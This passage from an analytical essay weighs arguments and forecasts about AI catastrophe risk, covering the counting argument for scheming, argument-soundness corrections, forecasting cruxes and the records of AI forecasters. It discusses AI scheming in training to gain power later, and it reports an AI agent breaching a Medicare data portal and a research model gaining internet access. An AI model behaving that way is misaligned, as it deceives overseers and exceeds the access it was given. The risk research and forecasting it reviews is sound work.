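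The speed of AI progress depends heavily on how much each doubling of AI ability speeds up research. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each further doubling needs 15% more research than the last. Ten doublings then take about twenty years if research never speeds up, about sixteen if each doubling makes research 5% faster, and about four if each makes it 50% faster. In the last case, most of the growth comes near the end. So Thorstad's own example allows for an intelligence explosion, although improving AI may be harder than improving chips.

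Evidence that AI helps with AI research bears on this premise, but the size of the effect matters. If writing code takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before, because someone has to run the experiments. AI progress could also speed up because of more chips or more money. Researchers could best test AI's contribution by giving similar teams the same computing power, letting only some of them use the newest AI, and comparing how much each team improved a model. They would then have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, because an explosion requires the speed-up to keep outpacing the growing difficulty of the research.

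Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that rapid growth will continue indefinitely, but it doesn't justify that much confidence. Refuting the hypothesis also wouldn't refute every argument that AI is dangerous. Carlsmith puts less weight than others on a sudden leap, and none of his six premises requires one. Slower growth would still make Disempowerment less likely, because people would have longer to notice and correct failures.

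### Trying the argument on a known case

When nobody can test an argument's premise directly, people can sometimes test its form by applying it to a case where the answer is known. If the same form leads to a false conclusion there, something is wrong with it. Häggström used this check when he replied that demanding exact blueprints would have ruled out concern about nuclear weapons in 1939.

The check has been important in the dispute about scheming, meaning that an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023). One argument for expecting scheming is based on counting possible goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, might behave well in training to protect its chance of achieving that goal. Far fewer goals would make an AI behave well because it wanted what its trainers wanted.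 According to this argument, schemers outnumber the other possible well-behaved systems, so training will probably produce a schemer.

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that a parallel argument would show that neural networks can't generalize to examples they haven't seen. Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs, and then meets ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label them, all compatible with a perfect score in training, and only one is entirely correct. If each were equally likely, the network would almost always make at least one mistake, and on average it would get only half the labels right. But trained networks often label new photographs very well.

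Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted combinations of a network's internal settings, which training adjusts, instead of behaviours. Many more combinations may produce a simple, general rule than any one of the erratic alternatives, so this count predicts that networks will often generalize, as they do.

This reply preserves counting as a method, but it also means that a long list of goals that would lead to scheming doesn't show that schemers are common. That would require showing that schemers occupy a larger share of the settings that training can reach, which a list of goals can't establish. Belrose and Pope's objection is therefore strong against the simple argument, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, because a network could generalize well to new photographs or tasks while pursuing the wrong goal.

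Carlsmith also uses a looser version of the argument, concluding only that so many goals would lead to scheming that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. This version holds up against the comparison with photographs, but it gives little help in deciding whether the probability of scheming is 5% or 50%.

Sceptics can run the same check on their own arguments. "A computer only manipulates numbers, so it can't really reason" has the same form as "a computer only manipulates numbers, so it can't play chess".

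### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

Even a careful estimate holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe, then:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

Imagine a safety argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. You think there is a 90% chance that the argument is sound, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it isn't. Your estimate should be:

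$$0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.0059$$

That is 0.59%, nearly six times the argument's own figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example. If a report's estimate of the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if the report is flawed, the overall estimate rises to just over one in a million.

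The chance that a report is wrong is usually higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

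Ord and colleagues recommend judging whether an argument is sound by looking separately at the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. Carlsmith's theory is that capable planners tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. His model is the list of six premises. His calculation is simple multiplication, so the doubt is mainly about the theory and the model. If you give the theory a 90% chance of being right, the model an 80% chance if the theory is right, and the calculation a 99.9% chance, the argument has about a 72% chance of being sound.

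Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most for very confident estimates. If there were a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning was flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, his estimate of 0.00002% would rise about 500-fold, to about 0.01%. The correction also lowers high estimates. Suppose a pessimist's argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe. If they think the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and that catastrophe has a 10% chance if it isn't, their overall estimate should be 78%.

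Any estimate of how likely a conclusion is to be true if the argument for it is unsound needs a basis, and 50% is not a neutral choice. If a proof that bridges are safe turned out to contain an error, we would rely on our other evidence about bridges rather than assume a 50% chance that they were unsafe. We have less other evidence about superintelligence, so people who agree about an argument's flaws may still disagree about how likely its conclusion is.

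A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If each argument then has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. But if both arguments depend on the AI not recognizing a test, a model that does recognize it could defeat both, and the chance would be much closer to 10%.

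## Finding near-term questions that bear on distant outcomes

Some steps of an argument about superintelligence are untestable in the near term, however finely someone divides the argument. For example, only the event itself could confirm Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise. But people who disagree about a distant event may still agree that something they can observe by 2030 would make it more or less likely. Forecasters look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question.

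### How a crux works

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. An interviewer asks whether, by 2030, independent testers will find that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Maya gives this a 40% chance and says that it would raise her estimate of extinction to 30%. By conservation of expected evidence, her estimate if it doesn't happen has to be:

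$$\frac{0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.3}{0.6} = 0.133$$

In 2030, anyone can see what the testers found and whether Maya moved her estimate from 20% to 30% or 13.3%, as she said she would, even though nobody can check the estimate itself before 2100.

Not every crux is equally useful. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, rank them by value of information, or how far the answer is expected to move a forecast on another question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define it with logarithms. If U is the distant outcome and C is a "yes" to the near-term question, then:

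$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,K\big(P(U \mid C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,K\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\,P(U)\big)$$

$$K(p, q) = p \log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

K measures how far a new estimate p is from an old estimate q. It is 0.01223 for Maya's move from 20% to 30%, and 0.00665 for her move from 20% to 13.3%. The value of information is therefore:

$$0.4 \times 0.01223 + 0.6 \times 0.00665 \approx 0.0089$$

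The most informative question for her would be whether AI will cause extinction, which would score 0.217. Her crux scores 4.1% of that, yet its answer would move her estimate by 8 percentage points on average. A question can therefore be quite useful even if it scores only a few per cent of the maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities. They think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The formula also accounts for how likely each answer is. Asking about an event that would terrify Maya has little value if she gives it a one in 10,000 chance, because she already expects the answer to be "no".

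The measure depends entirely on what Maya expects to think. If she is wrong about what a successful test would imply, her crux can have a high value of information and still mislead her.

### Why two people can expect to disagree less

Maya can't consistently expect to become more or less worried, but she can expect her estimate and someone else's to end up closer together. Suppose Leo gives extinction a 1% chance and sees a 10% chance of a "yes" on the crux. He would move to 5.5% after a "yes" and 0.5% after a "no". The gap between him and Maya is now 19 percentage points, and it would grow to 24.5 after a "yes" or shrink to 12.8 after a "no".

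Maya thinks a "yes" is more likely than Leo does, so she expects him to be surprised. She expects his estimate to rise to 2.5% on average while hers stays at 20%, for an expected gap of 17.5 points. Leo expects Maya's estimate to fall to 15% on average while his stays at 1%, for an expected gap of 14 points.

If two people agree on how likely each answer to a crux is, neither would expect learning the answer to change the average percentage-point gap between their forecasts, unless an answer could reverse whose forecast is higher. So a good crux for bringing two people together is usually one whose answer they predict differently.

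Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected reduction in disagreement the value of discrimination. They measure the disagreement between estimates a and b as D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a). Then:

$$\text{VOD} = D_{\text{now}} - \big(w\,D_{\text{yes}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{no}}\big)$$

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, calculated by multiplying their odds, taking the square root, and converting the result back to a probability. Maya's odds are 2 to 3 and Leo's are 1 to 9, so w is about 21%. Their disagreement would fall from 0.265 to an expected 0.195, so the value of discrimination is about 0.07, or 26% of their initial disagreement. If the value of discrimination is negative, they should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

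### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one on AI risk over eight weeks in April and May 2023. It followed a larger forecasting tournament in which four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

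Eleven participants were "concerned" about AI. Most were AI safety researchers or researchers who knew AI well, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this group. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, but their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

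The groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study's definition, extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, is narrower than the one most writers use. It excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and in video calls, and they and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of most of these questions.

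The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Another now gave more weight to the possibility that an AI takeover would leave people alive.

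One sceptic gave catastrophe a probability of 0.000001%. He then noticed that he thought events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing his forecast, almost certainly upwards. This broke the rule of conservation of expected evidence. He concluded that his forecast was already too low and raised it tenfold.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, each group could summarize the other's best arguments much as that group would have. But a summary is a modest test of understanding, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

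### The cruxes they found

The table shows some of the questions, with each group's median probabilities of a "yes" by 2030 and of catastrophe given each answer. The medians in a row can come from different people, so unlike Maya's numbers, they aren't always consistent with each other.

| Question | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
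|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
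| A developer tries to disable its own AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question that did most to reduce disagreement was about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

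For the pair in the middle of the ranking, the gap was 22.7 points. It would grow to 30.3 after a "yes" and shrink to 19.2 after a "no". The compromise probability of a "yes" was 22%, so the expected gap was about 21.7, one point smaller than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, this reduction is about 5% of their disagreement. Most of the expected convergence would therefore come from the concerned participants becoming a little less worried if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030.

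A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%. Among concerned participants, some would be more worried because dangerous AI had come sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

The sceptics could not have expected any near-term question to change their forecasts much. Someone who gives an outcome a 0.1% probability can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that probability above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

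Both groups also thought they would learn something from whether people like themselves changed their minds. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the one about alignment researchers had the highest value of information for the concerned group, but the median sceptic would ignore the answer. The sceptics' top question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than to simply follow the crowd. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what evidence would change the colleague's mind.

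Participants disagreed about whether some events would make catastrophe more or less likely. They estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which people who promise abundance would presumably welcome. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. Of all 22 participants, ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Because some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI and others as a sign that people had learned to control it, such growth would not settle their disagreement about risk.

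These forecasts are unstable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, their median estimate of catastrophe if the answer was yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Concerned participants also misjudged how they would react to events. They often expected new policies to change their estimates very little, but several lowered them during the project because of new political attention to AI.

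### A thousand years and a long argument

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of these harms in the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

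The two groups expected the harm at different times. The concerned group put a 35% chance on it happening before 2100 and a 1% chance on it happening between 2200 and 3023. The sceptics put those chances at 7.6% and 20%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The similar totals make the sceptics look less complacent than the 0.12% figure does, and show that much of the dispute is about timing. But nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and two people can reach 30% and 40% for unrelated reasons. A sceptic who expects well-being to decline slowly in the 2700s doesn't share the fear that a misaligned AI will kill everyone in the 2040s.

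Concerned participants were also more willing than sceptics to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. Sceptics thought such arguments rarely predict what happens, and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how to interpret this. One suspected the concerned participants of special pleading, unless they also trust long arguments on other subjects. Another thought the difference came from the positions, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain it, while those who expect continuity can point to the record. Someone replied that this was true, but that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong warning sign.

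The reply is right that a position doesn't become more probable because it is harder to argue for. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within about two years, so their doubts are weaker evidence about 2100 than about next year. Researchers could test for special pleading by giving both groups multi-step arguments about past events whose outcomes the participants don't know, then comparing how much each group trusts the arguments and how often that trust is justified.

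### Asking experts for better questions

A crux that accounts for 5% of a disagreement may be the best available, or only the best that 22 people found in eight weeks. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic search. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking first for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for reasonably likely events that would change that probability a lot.

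Most interviews followed a scenario of increasing danger through three dates, typically 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each date, the interviewee named an event and re-estimated the probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how an event changes the probability of what comes after it.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. If there were no difference,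 chance would produce a result at least this strong in only about one in 40 studies.

One of the best questions asked whether AI systems would severely restrict many people's lives in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. It was worth 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions, which asked whether researchers would succeed in aligning superintelligence.

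The study had only eight forecasters, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because people on forecasting websites often choose questions they find interesting rather than ones that are informative about extinction. The study is good evidence that asking experts directly for informative questions helps. To find out whether the trees themselves help, researchers would have to ask a second group of experts for such questions without trees.

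### The 2030 questions in late 2026

At least one question from the adversarial collaboration has already been resolved. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

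Both groups had thought this unlikely by 2030, though the sceptics' forecast of 20% was better than the concerned group's 10%. Both also forecast that it would barely change their views on catastrophe. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was slightly lower after a "yes" than after a "no". A surprising result can be nearly useless as a crux if people don't think mathematical ability is what makes AI dangerous. But the groups spent ten minutes in 2023 forecasting their reactions, and a proof in 2026 may surprise them more than one in late 2029 would have.

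Another question, whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters, can't be settled until 2030. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. Both figures now look low, because in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters.

The answer to the question about testing in the United States may depend on its wording. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to top models, which isn't a testing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The answer matters little here, since the median participant in each group said it wouldn't change their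 estimate of the risk.

It is harder to say whether a developer has tried to disable a power-seeking AI. The study counts hacking on an AI's own initiative as power-seeking. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. A generous judge might combine incidents like these into a "yes", but a stricter judge would object that a temporary pause isn't an attempt to disable a system, and that the pause followed a different incident from the Medicare breach.

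The most important crux, whether an evaluator will find dangerous autonomous abilities, has at most a partial answer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. This is strong evidence of one dangerous ability, but the crux requires three others: planning replication, acquiring resources and evading deactivation outside a controlled setting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong argued that these differ greatly in difficulty. Leading models need specialized hardware, so part of the task might take a team of human engineers.

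People can change their estimates before they have a complete answer. Suppose new test results are three times as likely if the answer to Maya and Leo's crux will be "yes" as if it will be "no". Maya's probability of a "yes" rises from 40% to 67%, and Leo's from 10% to 25%. If the results bear on extinction only through the crux, her estimate of extinction rises from 20% to 24.4%, and his from 1% to 1.75%. The gap between their estimates grows from 19 points to almost 23, although hers is now 14 times his, down from 20 times.

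## What past predictions about AI show

Theories about superintelligence have no track record, but many people have made other predictions about AI that can now be checked, such as when a program would win a certain contest. A person's record on those predictions is evidence of whether their method works, and it is strongest for similar questions. If a doctor has been good at predicting which patients will survive pneumonia, her record is a good reason to trust her about the next pneumonia patient, but little reason to trust her about how long people will live in 2100.

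### How a record can mislead

What past predictions show about AI forecasting depends on how they were chosen. The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists forecasts about AI that failed and others that are still open. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 fellow AI researcher Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site has no category for forecasts that came true, so readers can't use it to work out how often AI forecasters are wrong. Someone could just as easily fill a site with things that computers now do but people said they never would. A fair record includes either all of a person's predictions or a selection made before anyone knew the results.

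Vague predictions are hard to score. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reports that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. But "dying" has no date, so someone could insist that Meta will still fail later. Zitron's reasoning is easier to check. He said that companies such as Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow, yet in 2025 the revenue of Google's parent company grew by 15% and Microsoft's by 17%. As Luu points out, a person can be right every time for the wrong reasons, so the reasons should be checked as well as the results.

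A few striking successes prove little if many people were guessing. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, at least one will probably get all ten right. Similarly, someone who makes a hundred bold predictions may become famous for the two that come true.

### Always about twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to judge AI forecasters as a group, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. Dates fifty years apart were common, and 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction.

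Forecasters may favor twenty years because it is soon enough to make their work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala's data didn't support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

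The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. If people say "twenty years" in every decade, their forecasts can't depend much on how close the technology is, and the occasional correct one will be right by accident.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016 that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. The column they had used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. Many predictions still fell about twenty years ahead, but the claim that experts were no different no longer held. Among researchers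 working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists.

Published predictions may also give dates that are too early on average. AI Impacts suggests that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and that predictions of early dates are more likely to be published.

There is good reason to expect such forecasts to be poor. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that people predict fairly well how long steady work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, whose age they took as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later.

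### A tournament with 169 forecasters

A better test is to ask many people the same precise questions and wait for the outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good near-term substitutes for the distant questions are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock nevertheless helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers designed its four stages to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

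The median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts also dropped out. The format of the questions may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect.

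By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7.2% |
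| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. An earlier experiment, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), had a similar result. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

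Across all the settled questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts did worse because they expected too much. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts may simply expect more from their own field, which would make their forecasts more accurate when it does surprisingly well and less accurate when it disappoints.

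Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat extending current trends.

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have been badly wrong for the Olympiad. The rules also don't settle what to expect from superintelligence, because a pessimist can extrapolate from the growth of AI's abilities while a sceptic extrapolates from humanity's long record of surviving new technologies.

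The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This doesn't show that the estimates are equally good, because the participants most worried about AI and those least worried had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions. Their scores on those questions would be similar whichever group was right about long-term risk.

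A commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that some of the best-performing forecasters elsewhere, including a team called Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter rightly warned that the sample was small, and that he or she might have noticed the pattern more easily because of sharing the team's worries.

### A prize problem solved early

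In 2025 a panel of experts surveyed by the institute gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Each problem has a prize of $1 million. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis met that condition in November 2026. Because the forecast counted help from AI, we can judge it without settling how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge.

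The panel was right to think a solution more likely than not, but the solution came very early. If the chance of a first solution had been the same in every year from 2026 to 2040, a 60% chance overall would mean about 6% a year. Anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have given 2026 a lower chance than that. The result therefore supports the view that progress would be faster than the panel expected.

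A single early success could be luck, but Alexander (2026) had already mentioned in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

### Pinker's doubts

Alexander wrote the letter mainly to challenge the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI threatens humanity. Alexander accuses Pinker of finding further progress implausible at every stage, starting in 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2.

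Pinker's 2022 forecast is the easiest to check, because his essay appears in full on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Critics had shown that GPT-3 made silly mistakes, such as failing to say how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Pinker answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", mainly because he thought the models lacked an inner model of the world, but GPT-4 later answered the trophy question correctly.

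Pinker's doubt was mild, and in the same essay he admitted that large networks had already refuted his intuitions about what they could do. He also wrote that even if the mistakes disappeared, this wouldn't show that AI was approaching general intelligence, a concept he considers meaningless. He wrote this before the results came in, so it wasn't an excuse, but it meant that better models could refute his forecast without counting against his main belief.

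Pinker's main belief, that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms for particular goals rather than a single quantity, can also be tested. If he is right, a model that is much better at mathematics should often be no better at translation or poetry. Alexander replies that, from GPT-2 to GPT-6, the models best at one kind of task were usually best at the others too, often without special training. This is evidence against Pinker's view, but it isn't decisive, because developers also train each new model on more material of every kind.

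In a 2023 interview, Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Whether he was wrong depends on the measure. An exam score with a maximum can't grow exponentially for long. But he was wrong if progress is measured by the length of programming tasks AI can complete, which the evaluator METR bases on how long the tasks take a person. By April 2026, that length was doubling every four months, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

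In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down a public debate and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about persuading an audience. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with drones killing the last survivors. In November, Pinker noted that its "modal (most likely) year" was only six weeks away.

Pinker is right to hold both sides to the same standard. But the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2027 and extinction following in 2030. If 2027 passes without a superintelligence, that will be evidence against the scenario's timing but little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

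### Yudkowsky's forecasts

Yudkowsky has also been wrong about dates. In 2001 he expected the AI his institute planned to build to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He has long since disowned his writings from that period.

Yudkowsky was also wrong about how AI would advance. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson defends his own earlier scepticism partly by recalling that Yudkowsky didn't expect huge progress from simply making neural networks bigger. Yudkowsky seems to have thought someone would discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Hardly anyone foresaw what happened. Kurzweil did, but Aaronson adds that Kurzweil also made many other confident predictions.

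Yudkowsky was already warning about superintelligence when he expected it to arrive by a route other than the neural networks that companies later built. Some of his reasons for the extinction claim, such as the usefulness of power for almost any goal, don't depend on the route. But the argument that gradient descent produces alien drives is about those networks, so his early warnings can't count as successful predictions of such drives.

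Yudkowsky did better on the Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2022 he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had publicly compared their forecasts that AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, and Christiano 8%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in time, so the likelihood ratio favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1, and over the superforecasters' 2.3% by about 7 to 1. This is a respectable result, although he too thought a gold medal was unlikely. But the forecast was about AI's abilities, and most of his dispute with the optimists is about the goals AI will have.

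### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and filled it with dates and numbers so that people could check it. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The predictions behind that average varied in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The real score rose to 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company was worth $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

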